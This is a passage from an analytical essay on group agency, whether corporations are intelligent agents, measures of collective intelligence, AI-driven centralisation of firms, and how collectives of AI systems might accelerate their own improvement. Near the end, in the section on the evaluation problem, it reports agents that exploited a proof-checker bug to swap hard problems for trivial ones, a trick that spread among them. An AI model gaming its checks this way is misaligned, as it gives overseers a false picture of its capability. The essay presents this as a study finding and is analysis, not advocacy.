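No change of procedure fully solves the problem. Franz Dietrich and List proved in 2007 that, for connected questions, no reasonable rule except dictatorship prevents strategic voting. List and Pettit hope instead that a group could develop a culture in which members approve of honest voting. Moen replies that this would work only if members knew each other's real views, wanted each other's approval, and disapproved of strategic votes. He thinks members are unlikely to disapprove when most of them like the result.

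Moen's examples show that members have a motive to vote strategically, but how often they do so probably varies a great deal. Judges who publish their reasons may have to defend them in later cases, while party members bargaining in private have more freedom. Moen also accepts that strategic voting leaves the group's judgments consistent. His objection therefore weakens the claim that groups form attitudes independently of their members more than it weakens the claim that groups have attitudes and act on them.

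### Are group agents fictions?

Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, rejects three ways of denying that group agents are real. The first is to treat talk of what a company wants as a metaphor. The second is to attribute the agency to some person or people instead, such as the company's owner. The third is to claim that we can explain the social world without group agents. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, has since reopened the question.

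Pettit's account in *Five elements* contains a reply to each. Against the metaphor view, he points out that an organised group has a settled way of responding to new circumstances, even after its members change. The strangers on the beach have no such way of responding.

In answering the second view, Pettit concedes that if a group just follows one person's wishes, we could describe it as that person acting with many helpers. He thinks this description doesn't fit when members have to construct a view together, because the result may differ from what most of them think. A firm whose founder decides everything is therefore a much weaker example of an independent group agent than a court or a company with a divided board.

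He can answer the view that group agents are dispensable by pointing to commitments. A woman who says she intends to move house may later explain that she had misread her own feelings. A company can't use this excuse about its official plans, because announcing them is what makes them its plans. It can also promise not to change them, and other people rely on such promises when they sign contracts. Someone who regards group agents as fictions could accept all this and say that the fiction is useful. They would then disagree with him less about how companies behave than about whether that behaviour is enough to make something an agent.

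*Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (Townsend, 2013) raises a different puzzle, about Pettit's view that people become a group agent by starting to reason as a group. It is hard to see how they could do this unless they were already an agent. One answer is that the founders need only shared action. Strangers can form a human chain without first being a group agent, and several people can likewise agree on a constitution and begin to follow it.

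### Consciousness and responsibility

An agent need not be conscious or morally responsible. The robot that stands bottles upright meets Pettit's standard for an agent, but we have no reason to think on that basis that it feels anything. Moen reports that List and Pettit have both argued that group agents must be aware of their own attitudes to keep them consistent. Accurate minutes and someone to check them could provide this kind of awareness, and List has tentatively argued that groups have no experiences. Responsibility requires the ability to understand and respond to moral reasons, so a dog is an agent but isn't morally responsible. People who disagree about group agency can still agree about responsibility. Moen doubts that treating groups as agents helps to explain what they do, but accepts that we may be right to hold some of them responsible. Holding a company responsible in law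 has also been difficult. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, killing 193 people, an official inquiry found carelessness throughout the company that ran it. The prosecution of the company for manslaughter failed because the law required a senior individual who was personally guilty. Parliament changed the law in 2007, and British courts can now convict a company for the way its senior managers organised its work.

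## Whether organisations are intelligent

An organisation can be an agent and still be bad at solving problems. The company that ran the *Herald of Free Enterprise* made plans and competed for passengers, but its captains couldn't tell from the bridge whether the bow doors were shut. Captains had asked for warning lights, and managers on shore had dismissed the request. The company therefore did nothing about the danger that sank the ship, although people in the company knew about it. To judge whether an organisation is intelligent, we need to know how well it uses what its members know.

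### From Hobbes to "slow AI"

People compared organisations with artificial minds long before computers. In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes called the state an "artificial man" that people build for their own protection, with counsellors as its memory and laws as its reason and will. In 1950 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, described armies and corporations as "machines of flesh and blood". He worried that people would hand decisions to them, or to machines of metal, without thinking hard enough about what they were asking for.

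Herbert Simon studied how officials and managers make decisions with limited time and attention, and in the mid-1950s he helped write one of the first AI programs, which proved theorems in logic. Neither a manager nor the program could examine every option, so both needed rules of thumb for finding a good one. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* applies Simon's phrase "artificial systems of human society" to today's large AI models, which it likens to markets and state bureaucracies.

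In a 2017 talk, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross called companies "slow AI" and treated their pursuit of profit as a preview of what badly designed machines might do. The economist Brad DeLong uses the same phrase for markets, bureaucracies and democracies in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (2025).

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, develops the comparison furthest in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022). He points out that all three simplify the world before they process it. A market works with prices, a benefits office with the boxes on a form, and an image-recognition program with pixels. They then find patterns without understanding what causes them. For example, a benefits office may record that a claimant missed an appointment but have no box for the reason.

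Danzig advises supervising AI systems as we supervise junior officials, with probation, audits and the possibility of removal, instead of testing them once before use. This is sensible whether or not a bureaucracy is intelligent. But his comparison doesn't do much to settle that question, because he uses "intelligence" loosely enough to include markets, which have no goals. He also leaves out senior managers, who he thinks do reason about causes. He wrote in January 2022, before ChatGPT, so his picture of machines that only match patterns fits current systems less well.

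### Kuipers's argument

Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, makes the stronger claim that corporations literally are artificially intelligent agents. His argument has six steps.

1. According to a leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, an agent is anything that we can view as perceiving its surroundings and acting on them.
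2. A corporation gathers information, has goals, makes plans and uses its resources to carry them out.
3. An intelligent agent must also store knowledge. A corporation keeps some in databases, reports and memos, and most of it in the minds and skills of its people, including their sense of how things are done there.
4. It must draw inferences from that knowledge. A corporation does this partly through set business processes. In other cases one person proposes something, and colleagues check it against the corporation's goals and values before anyone acts.
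5. A large corporation is a different agent from any of its members. Apple forced out its co-founder Steve Jobs in 1985, which would have been impossible if Apple and Jobs were the same agent.
6. The state creates corporations through a legal agreement, so they are artificial.

A business process can draw an inference. For example, one employee of an insurer records that a pipe burst in an empty house, and another establishes that the house had been empty for 70 days. The policy excludes houses left empty for more than 60 days, so the company refuses the claim, although perhaps nobody there considered all three facts together.

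Kuipers also applies the argument to charities, unions, churches and governments. He excludes very small companies, whose agency he can't distinguish from that of their founders. In slides for the same talk, he says a corporation's intelligence is "only partly" distinct from that of its people, because they do its thinking.

He thinks corporations are probably not conscious, so they can't feel guilt or shame and therefore have no conscience. He also thinks they lack imagination, the ability to picture something that doesn't yet exist. Apple had to rely on Jobs for that. He hopes corporations can likewise learn to rely on their employees' moral sense instead of overriding it in pursuit of profit.

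The first step is weaker than it looks because the textbook definition of an agent covers even a thermostat. Most of the argument therefore rests on the steps about knowledge and inference, where Kuipers is inconsistent. He credits the corporation with knowledge that exists only in its employees' minds, but not with the imagination that exists in the same minds. If what Apple's engineers knew was Apple's knowledge, then what Jobs pictured was Apple's imagination, at least once the company had adopted it as a plan. The alternative is to credit both the knowledge and the imagination to the people, which leaves the corporation with only its documents and procedures.

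Jobs's departure shows that Apple was not the same thing as Jobs, but Apple may still have been nothing more than the directors and managers who removed him. Kuipers replies that office politics is how a corporation makes up its mind, much as competing signals between nerve cells determine what a person does. This reply is fair if we already accept that a corporation has a mind.

He also says that Darwinian selection gives corporations a drive to survive. The evidence that selection between companies is weak counts against this. So does a legal rule he himself describes, which requires the directors of an American company to get the best price for shareholders once its sale is inevitable. An agent with a drive to survive would be unlikely to accept that duty.

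### More, faster or better

Even if a company is an intelligent agent, it may not be more intelligent than a person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, and AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, applies them to corporations.

| Form | What it means | How corporations compare |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Thinking as a person does, but much faster | They fail on tasks that nobody can divide |
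| Collective | Many minds that together far outperform any existing group | They come closest here, though Bostrom reserves the term for much more powerful systems |
| Quality | Thinking far better than any person | They probably fail |

A company can do far more than one person, such as design every part of a phone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. Whether it can do a given job faster depends on how much of the job people can do at the same time. Suppose a job would take one person 100 days, and 10 of those days are spent on steps that must be done in sequence. With *n* people it takes at least 10 + 90/*n* days. Ten people need at least 19 days and a hundred need about 11, but no number of people can do it in fewer than 10. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

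Doing what no member could do is harder to define. No single engineer has the time or knowledge to design a whole airliner, including its engines, wings and electronics. But somebody in the group can design each part, so the group's knowledge is broader than any member's, though its thinking is no deeper. AISafety.info's example of deeper thinking is general relativity, which ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent. This is plausible, though Einstein relied on his friend Marcel Grossmann for the geometry that the theory needed.

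### Kasparov against the World

In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, began a game on a Microsoft website against anyone who wanted to play. Each side had 24 hours per move, and the World team chose its moves by vote. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Four young experts recommended moves. One of them, 15-year-old Irina Krush, collected and organised analysis from players on an online forum. On the tenth move the team surprised Kasparov with an idea of Krush's, and the outcome stayed uncertain for months. Kasparov won in October after 62 moves, and said that he had never put so much effort into a game.

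Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, from a site where Eliezer Yudkowsky explained his ideas about AI, cites the game to show that a large group can't play far above the level of its strongest player. It adds that a company the size of Microsoft could not have beaten the world Go champion in 2010, because its other employees would have added little to what its best player could do.

The chess game is weaker evidence than this suggests. In the strict sense, a group is collectively intelligent if it does better than its best member alone, and Kasparov wasn't a member of the World team. The team certainly played far better than its average voter. It probably played better than any of its four advisers would have alone, though nobody tested this.

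Poor organisation also hurt the team. Somebody cast fraudulent votes late in the game, and when Krush's analysis of the 58th move reached the website too late, the voters chose a different move and soon lost. Kasparov could also read much of the team's analysis on the public forum. The game shows that adding tens of thousands of ordinary players doesn't reliably produce a champion, but it doesn't establish how well 50,000 people could play at their best, because a different procedure might have saved the team.

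### Are companies a good model for superintelligent AI?

Some people argue that companies are already superintelligent agents, because they outperform individuals and pursue profit instead of human welfare. Some of them conclude that companies are the real danger, and others that superintelligent AI will be no more dangerous than companies. Yudkowsky and Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, reject both conclusions because they think companies and superintelligent machines differ too much.

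Miles considers a company that asks many employees for ideas and uses the best one. If the quality of ideas averages 100, with a standard deviation of 10, the best of ten ideas averages 115, the best of a hundred 125, and the best of a thousand 132. Each tenfold increase in staff adds less than the one before. Real employees would do worse, because people with similar training tend to have similar ideas. The company also can never get an idea that none of its employees could have had.

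An organisation also needs somebody to recognise the best idea. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, one of its moves looked like a mistake to expert commentators but helped it win the game. A committee of Go experts would probably have rejected that move if one of them had suggested it.

Yudkowsky adds other differences. A company can't redesign its employees' brains or react faster than they do, whereas an AI system might rewrite its own algorithms and run at much higher speeds. Copies of an AI system might cooperate perfectly, while employees have their own interests. A tobacco company may harm its customers for decades, but its staff would refuse to carry out a plan that killed everyone, themselves included. Companies also face rivals and governments of similar ability, and governments can punish executives personally.

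Organisations often pursue their goals badly too. The Indian textile firms, for example, had overlooked profitable management practices that outside consultants could see. As Alchian stressed, a firm can beat its rivals without performing well. Modern corporations may be "the best profit maximisers any human has ever seen", as one participant says in the forum discussion *What is the relevance of profit per employee*, and still be poor at maximising profit.

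There are good replies to parts of this case. One reader of AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* suggests that human minds could interact in a way that reproduces a greater intelligence, so that a company's structure adds more than extra workers would. The experiment in which people improved a wheel without understanding it gives this some support. A group can keep a design because it works, even if no member would have recognised it as good beforehand, but only where trials take few resources.

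DeepMind's employees could not have beaten Lee at Go by conferring over the board. Instead they built AlphaGo, which had already beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil. When a company can't combine its members' strength at one task, it can sometimes replace that task with one they can divide, such as writing software. To keep his comparison simple, Miles sets aside companies that use AI, but people built AlphaGo through ordinary human teamwork.

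These replies suggest that companies are more capable than Yudkowsky and Miles allow, but they don't restore the argument that superintelligent AI would be no more dangerous than a company. Companies are relatively safe partly because they are slow and need the cooperation of people who can refuse. A company that replaced its staff with AI would lose both limits. Kuipers imagined such a company in 2012, possibly in finance, with no human workers or even shareholders.

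### The collective-intelligence factor

Psychologists have tried to measure the intelligence of small groups directly. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is the basis for the idea of general intelligence in individuals. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) looked for the same pattern in 192 groups, with 699 people in total.

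In the first of two studies by Woolley and colleagues, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and negotiations. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28. The researchers then used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying scores that can account for many results. One factor, which they called *c*, accounted for 43% of the variation in the groups' scores, and the next for only 18%. In the second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, the corresponding figures were 44% and 20%.

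These percentages need some care. If *k* tests all have the same correlation *r* with each other, the first factor accounts for this share of the variation:

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

With five tests and a correlation of 0.28, the formula gives 42%, almost the same as the 43% found in the first study. But five unrelated tests would give 20%, so the groups' results had something in common, but less than 43% might suggest. When Woolley and colleagues used a method that counts only variation shared between tests, the figures fell to 31% and 35%.

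More surprisingly, *c* was only weakly correlated with the members' average intelligence (0.15 across both studies). In the first study, *c* predicted how well groups played draughts against a computer (a correlation of 0.52), but neither the members' average intelligence nor that of the cleverest member reliably did. Groups had a higher *c* if their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, or took more equal turns in conversation. Groups with more women also had a higher *c*, largely because women did better on the test of reading emotions.

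*The Structure of Group Task Performance* (Credé and Howardson, 2017) re-examined data from six samples and found weak support for *c*, which explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. It also suggested that some groups had hardly tried. A group that hardly tries does badly on every task, so scores correlate across tasks for reasons unrelated to ability. Groups in the same study or setting may also resemble each other, which can inflate the correlations. *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (Woolley, Kim and Malone, 2018) is a reply to the paper.

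Every later attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce *c* succeeded, while every independent attempt failed at least partly. Some of the independent studies did find a general factor, but two of the researchers, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta, concluded that it mostly reflected the intelligence of the individual members. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) combined results from 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between *c* and performance on separate tasks, so *c* accounts for about 7% of the variance in that performance. The members' average intelligence was an even weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.06, though earlier reviews of group performance had put that correlation at 0.28.

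In the same year, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) analysed 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and reported strong support for *c*. How the members worked together predicted *c* best, followed by their individual skill and then by the make-up of the group. This is the largest analysis, but Woolley and Thomas Malone, who had proposed *c*, helped write it. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) uses a dataset of the same size and divides *c* into collective memory, attention and reasoning. *High-performing teams* (Rowe and others) found no significant link between collective intelligence and turn-taking, reading emotions or the share of women, and found that conscientious members were a better sign of a capable group.

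Some groups are probably better than others across many tasks, but it is unclear how much of the difference comes from their members. Either way, *c* can't show that groups are intelligent in the strict sense, because it measures differences between groups, and a high-scoring group may still do worse than its best member would alone.

In 2006 Patrick Laughlin and his colleagues gave students puzzles in which they had to work out which digit each of ten letters stood for. Groups of three, four or five did better than the best of the same number of people working alone, while pairs only matched the better of two individuals. So small groups can outperform their best members on problems where a member can easily show the others that an answer is right, which isn't possible for many decisions in business and politics.

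### Why organisations fall short

Organisations often have trouble using what their members know because people can't pass information on quickly. A person can tell colleagues only a small part of what she has learned, and they have to spend time listening. In a hierarchy, the loss grows with each level. Suppose each manager has eight subordinates but can take in only as much as one of them knows. Each manager then misses seven-eighths of what the subordinates know. After four levels, the head of a firm with 4,096 front-line workers receives 1/4,096 of their combined knowledge, as much as one worker has.

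More direct contact doesn't easily solve this. If 100 branches each send information directly to all the others, they need 9,900 one-way channels. Sending everything through headquarters takes only 100 links, but headquarters then becomes the bottleneck.

Members also have reasons to hide or distort information. At the American bank Wells Fargo, managers set sales targets that staff could not meet honestly, and employees opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for, which made the bank's figures for new accounts look excellent. Managers can punish such behaviour, but they first have to find out about it from people who may share the blame. However, the independence that lets employees mislead their managers also lets them refuse to take part in a fraud or report it to the police.

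The economist Friedrich Hayek described a further limit in 1945, during a debate about whether a central board could plan an economy. Much of what planners need to know concerns particular times and places, such as which lorry is about to return half empty. People often can't put this knowledge into words, and it may be out of date before it reaches the centre. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should make the decisions, with prices to coordinate them. When tin becomes scarce, for example, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why.

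A large company has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its managers coordinate people mostly by telling them what to do, so they have to gather knowledge that in a market could stay with the people who have it.

### How AI might change Hayek's problem

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI could make central control much more practical. They model a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. If the parties fall out, whoever owns a café can still use it, so ownership affects how much effort each party puts in.

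Two numbers matter most. The first, λ, is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters runs the cafés together. The second, α, is the value of that effort when the manager runs her café alone, as a fraction of its value when she and headquarters run it together.

The parties share the proceeds by a rule called the Shapley value, which pays each of them the average of what they add to the possible partnerships. For a manager, the partnership of all three gets a weight of 1/3, a partnership with headquarters alone gets 1/6, and working by herself gets 1/2. The first part of her reward is the same whoever owns the cafés. If headquarters owns them, the rest is proportional to λ/6, because she has no café to run by herself. If she owns her café, it is proportional to 1/6 + α/2. Central ownership therefore gives her more reason to make an effort if λ/6 > 1/6 +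 α/2, which simplifies to:

λ > 1 + 3α

Central ownership always gives headquarters more reason to make an effort, so above this threshold it is better for the chain as a whole. If α is 0.2, coordination has to make a manager's effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

Hayek's objection removes this advantage. If only the manager can know what her neighbourhood likes, headquarters can't use her café without her. Owning all the cafés then brings headquarters no extra benefit when it works with just one manager, and local ownership is always better.

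Even if the knowledge can travel, headquarters may not have time to use it. Suppose there are *N* cafés and headquarters can process information from only *K* of them. For similar cafés, the condition for central ownership becomes:

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, the thresholds are:

| Cafés that headquarters can process | λ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 20 | 6.0 |
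| 50 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

AI could change both conditions. It can turn knowledge that used to stay in people's heads into data. For example, a retailer can learn from its till records which customers keep buying peppermint ice cream. AI can also read far more reports than any manager, which raises *K*. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

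Older technology has already had some of these effects. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and give out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store stocked. Between 1977 and 2007, single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales and jobs fell from about half to a third. But large chains also buy more cheaply, so information technology can explain only part of that fall.

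Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several reasons why some decisions may stay local. AI systems can struggle with rare cases that have little data, and some decisions can't wait for a message to reach the centre and return. Laws may require a human doctor or judge, and people may prefer one anyway. Machines could also make the world harder to plan for by creating new situations. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

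The model also assumes that knowledge reaches headquarters undistorted. The Wells Fargo accounts show that people may distort figures when they know how their bosses will use them, and better computers don't remove the motive. A café manager who no longer decides anything also has less reason to learn what her neighbourhood likes. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that centralisation may discourage people from investing in their own skills. The central system could then run short of the local knowledge it was built to collect, unless it can learn the same things directly from customers.

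## Why collectives of AI systems might evolve faster than human societies

People in an organisation can pass on only a little of what they know at a time, but AI systems can share some of their knowledge by copying files. This is one reason some researchers expect large groups of AI systems to accumulate know-how faster than people do. The argument has five premises.

1. Human capabilities grew mainly because people learned from each other and added to what they had learned.
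2. Such growth is faster when learners copy quickly and accurately, when an improvement reaches many of them, and when they try many variants.
3. AI systems can do all this better than people.
4. They can also change their own design, which people can't.
5. Nothing else slows the process enough to cancel these advantages.

The history of the last three centuries supports the first premise. Henrich's model and most of the group experiments support the second, though the paper plane experiment is an exception. The other three premises are about AI, and the fifth is the hardest to establish.

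### How AI systems pass on what they learn

A language model consists mostly of billions of numbers called weights, which developers set by training the model on examples. In most current products, the weights stay fixed after training.

The simplest way to pass on what a model has learned is to copy its weights. A trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes, which a data-centre link running at 100 gigabits a second can send in under three minutes. The copy can then do everything the original can, whereas a surgeon has to teach each trainee from the beginning. But the copy also has all the original's faults, and copying alone can't combine the skills of two models that have learned different things.

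AI agents can also write notes, programs and records of what they have tried, for other agents to read. People do the same with manuals, but Genewein and colleagues point out that today's models can take in several books in seconds. The text is copied without errors, though two models may interpret the same note differently. Reading a note doesn't change a model's weights, so an agent can use the note only while it has access to it.

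Developers can train one model on another's answers, a method called distillation. This is the closest counterpart to human teaching, because the student learns from what the teacher produces without access to its internal workings. It works between models of different designs, and the student keeps what it learns in its weights. But some of the teacher's ability is lost, and a record of decisions may not show what the person making them knew. If each generation learns indiscriminately from the output of the last, quality can stall or decline. Selecting which outputs to train on helps prevent this. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, searched ahead for better chess moves than its first guess and then trained on the moves it found.

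Copies of an AI model can pool their training updates, which humans have no way to do. During training, a computer works out how to adjust each of the model's weights to reduce its errors. Developers can give different examples to many copies of a model, average the adjustments, and apply the average to every copy. If a thousand copies each work through a thousand medical cases, all of them change in response to a million cases. The copies must share the same design, however, and a case that only one copy has seen counts for just a thousandth of the average.

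| Method | Speed | Fidelity | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human teaching | Minutes to years | Partial, but a teacher can correct mistakes | A few learners at a time, or many through books |
| Copying weights | Minutes | Exact | Any number of suitable computers |
| Sharing memory and files | Seconds | Exact text, which the reader must interpret | Any agent with access |
| Training on outputs | Hours to months | Partial | Models of any design |
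| Pooling updates | Continuous during training | An average of what the copies learn | Copies of one model |

The third premise is therefore largely correct about speed and reach, but the most faithful methods work only between copies of the same model. Companies also control who can use them. A developer can copy its own models freely but not its rivals', so knowledge may spread within minutes inside one company but much more slowly between companies.

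### What the rate equation predicts

In Waring and Wood's rate equation, the change per year equals heritability times the selection differential, divided by generation time. For spear-throwing technique, which people taught a year after learning it, the calculated change was 0.09 standard deviations a year.

Suppose instead that a thousand AI agents each keep a file of instructions for repairing software. Every week their operator picks the better files, which beat the average by the same 0.3 standard deviations, and gives each agent a copy of one. The copies are exact, so heritability is 1, and the generation time is a week. The rate is then 0.3 × 52 = 15.6 standard deviations a year, 173 times the rate for teaching.

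As with spear-throwing, the gains would soon shrink. If the spread among the files halves every week and nobody writes anything new, the weekly gains are 0.3, 0.15, 0.075 and so on, which never add up to more than 0.6. Exact copying makes this shortage of variation worse, because human learners produce new variants by making mistakes. A collective can therefore keep evolving quickly only if it also produces new ideas quickly.

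It also needs fast tests, because generation time includes the time spent finding out which files are better. If testing takes three months, the rate falls to 1.2 standard deviations a year, which is still 13 times as fast as teaching but loses most of the benefit of rapid copying.

Whole models also have short generation times by human standards. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026.

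### Three routes of recursive improvement

Genewein and colleagues distinguish three ways AI systems could help produce better AI systems, and match each to a process in human evolution.

The "genetic" route changes a system's design, meaning its code, training method or the chips it runs on. The design determines how much ability the system can get from a given amount of data and computing power.

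The "memetic" route accumulates results that save effort later, such as proofs, software tools, simulators and records of reasoning. Agents can look these up when needed, or developers can train the next model on them.

The "cooperative" route divides work among specialists. Specialists need fewer resources to do the same work, and the group can use what it saves to add members and specialise further. Genewein and colleagues give the example of Einstein, who could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, even with access to every relevant book.

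The "genetic" route could matter much more for AI than genes have for recent human progress, because a developer can rewrite a training program in a day and try it on a small model soon after. This is the advantage described in the fourth premise.

The routes are more connected than their biological names suggest. Engineers learn how to design AI systems from papers, code and colleagues, so improvements in design also depend on culture. An AI system that rewrites its training program uses the same shared knowledge. Unlike in human history, this knowledge can now improve the learner itself as well as its tools.

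The cooperative route is the least developed. Genewein and colleagues note that AI "specialists" are often the same general model with different instructions, and that groups of these specialists gain mostly by working in parallel. They leave open whether deeper specialisation will matter much.

They also suggest that AI agents could form fully automated firms, which might be group agents. Somebody could design such a firm, or it could emerge as AI services trade with each other. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, so the firm would need fewer layers of management and could make more decisions centrally.

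Staffing a firm with copies of one model that share the same goals would make it more effective, but not necessarily a better example of a group agent. List and Pettit's argument depends on members who disagree, and such a firm might be more like a single agent working in many places at once.

### Slow steps

An obvious objection to the fifth premise is that physical experiments take time. AI agents could propose a thousand drugs in an afternoon, but patients would still take months to respond to them. Genewein and colleagues add that chemical reactions have their own speeds, and that nobody can simulate complex organisms or weather precisely enough over long periods to replace observation.

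Amdahl's law, which limits how much a large team can speed up a job, applies here too. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80% of the work 100 times faster but leaves the rest unchanged. The project now takes 20 + 80/100 = 20.8 days, which is about 4.8 times faster. Even if the accelerated part took no time, the project would be only five times faster.

| Share of the work that runs 100 times faster | Speed-up of the whole | Limit if that share took no time |
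|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 50.3 | 100 |

Automating 99% of tasks instead of 95% triples the overall speed, so the hardest tasks to automate can matter more than all the easy ones.

AI research involves fewer physical experiments than medicine, but some of its steps are still slow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, makes the most detailed recent case for rapid acceleration. It reports that training a leading model can take three months or more. If developing a model takes six months and training accounts for three of them, doing everything else instantly would only double the pace.

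Developers can partly avoid this limit by continuing to train a finished model and by looking for training methods that need less computation. Amdahl's law also assumes that the steps stay the same, but when planning becomes faster, researchers can plan more carefully and run fewer experiments. Chan and colleagues acknowledge, however, that nobody knows how far these remedies can shrink the slow part.

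### Weak tests of what is better

Selection improves a collective only if it favours better variants. A chess program can learn whether a move was good by playing on, and a computer can check a formal proof. Nobody has a comparable test of general research ability, particularly for systems that outperform the people judging them. Genewein and colleagues call this the Evaluation Problem and think it could make recursive improvement stall or degenerate.

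According to the rate equation, selection improves systems less when test scores correlate weakly with real quality. If the correlation is 0.5, selecting the best scorers produces only half the improvement that a perfect test would. If it is zero, there is no improvement, and if it is negative, the systems get worse. When a test favours the wrong variants, fast copying spreads them as efficiently as it would spread good ones. In one study that Genewein and colleagues describe, agents discovered that a bug in a proof checker let them replace hard problems with trivial ones, and the trick soon spread through the group.

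AI can help write new tests and look for cheating. Developers could also judge systems by their contributions to science, which are harder to fake than answers to a fixed set of questions. But important discoveries are rare and often take years to confirm, so judging systems this way may be slower.

### Too little variety and too much coordination

Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, and an AI agent uses about 500,000 on a task that takes a human researcher a working day. That is enough for the equivalent of 20 million researchers, although the true figure could be ten times larger or smaller. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

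Twenty million copies of one researcher are worth much less than 20 million different researchers, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the company averages the copies' estimates of some quantity. If any two copies' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of all 20 million is only as accurate as the average of two independent estimates. Different instructions and data would lower the correlation, but nobody has established by how much.

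All current models may also share a limit because they learn from human writing. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, argues that systems trained on human concepts may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues illustrate this "abstraction barrier" with a hypothetical model trained only on science from before Newton. They think it would be very unlikely to reach general relativity because it would lack ideas such as calculus and universal gravitation. But no single person could have got from that science to general relativity either. It took a long succession of people who experimented and published, and it is an open question whether AI collectives could do the same.

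Coordination also takes time. Suppose every member of a team has to read a daily report from each of the others, and each report takes 1% of a working day to read. A team of *n* members then does roughly *n*(1 − *n*/100) days' worth of other work each day. This peaks at 25 days' worth with 50 members, and falls to zero with 100 members because they spend the whole day reading. If AI agents read a hundred times faster, the most productive size rises to 5,000. Faster communication makes larger teams worthwhile but doesn't remove the limit, so a collective of millions would still need to divide into groups and decide what each group must tell the others.

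### Whether the process can speed itself up

These obstacles would slow a collective, but a slow start can still lead to rapid growth if each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Chan and colleagues examine this possibility for software alone, because companies can put better software to use at once, while new chip factories take years to build. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of progress into months or less.

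Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the amount of research labour. Their model is:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

The left side is the speed at which software improves. A higher λ means extra researchers contribute more, and a higher β means new ideas become harder to find as software improves. If AI does all the research, better software also means more or better researchers, so *E* is proportional to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if *r* = λ/β is greater than 1 and gradually slows down if *r* is less than 1.

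Chan and colleagues use average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, drawn from historical data on three areas of AI research. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress is ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half.

This result depends heavily on *r*, which is very uncertain. The central estimates for the three areas range from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the 90% intervals extend below 1, one of them to 0.38. If λ were 0.81 instead of 1.40 and β stayed the same, *r* would be 0.8 and each doubling would take 15% longer than the last.

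A value of 1.40 for λ is also surprising, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas larger groups usually duplicate some of their work. A likely reason, according to Chan and colleagues, is that computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more powerful computers. They accept that this would make *r* too high. But the estimates also leave out many improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make *r* too low.

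The model also assumes that there is enough computing power for experiments. The limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, but it might if small experiments reliably predict what will work at large scale.

Genewein and colleagues are less worried about research getting harder. Maintaining the usual rate of progress in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. But they estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, because computing gets 1.5 times cheaper, spending rises 2.5 times and algorithms become three times as efficient. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after 15 months. This would provide the extra researchers, but wouldn't remove the need for larger or slower experiments.

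### Measurements of AI's share in AI research

Most figures on how far AI has automated AI research come from the companies that build AI. Anthropic's figure for September was 26%, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. According to Chan and colleagues, this is the share of work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, and it was 1% in March.

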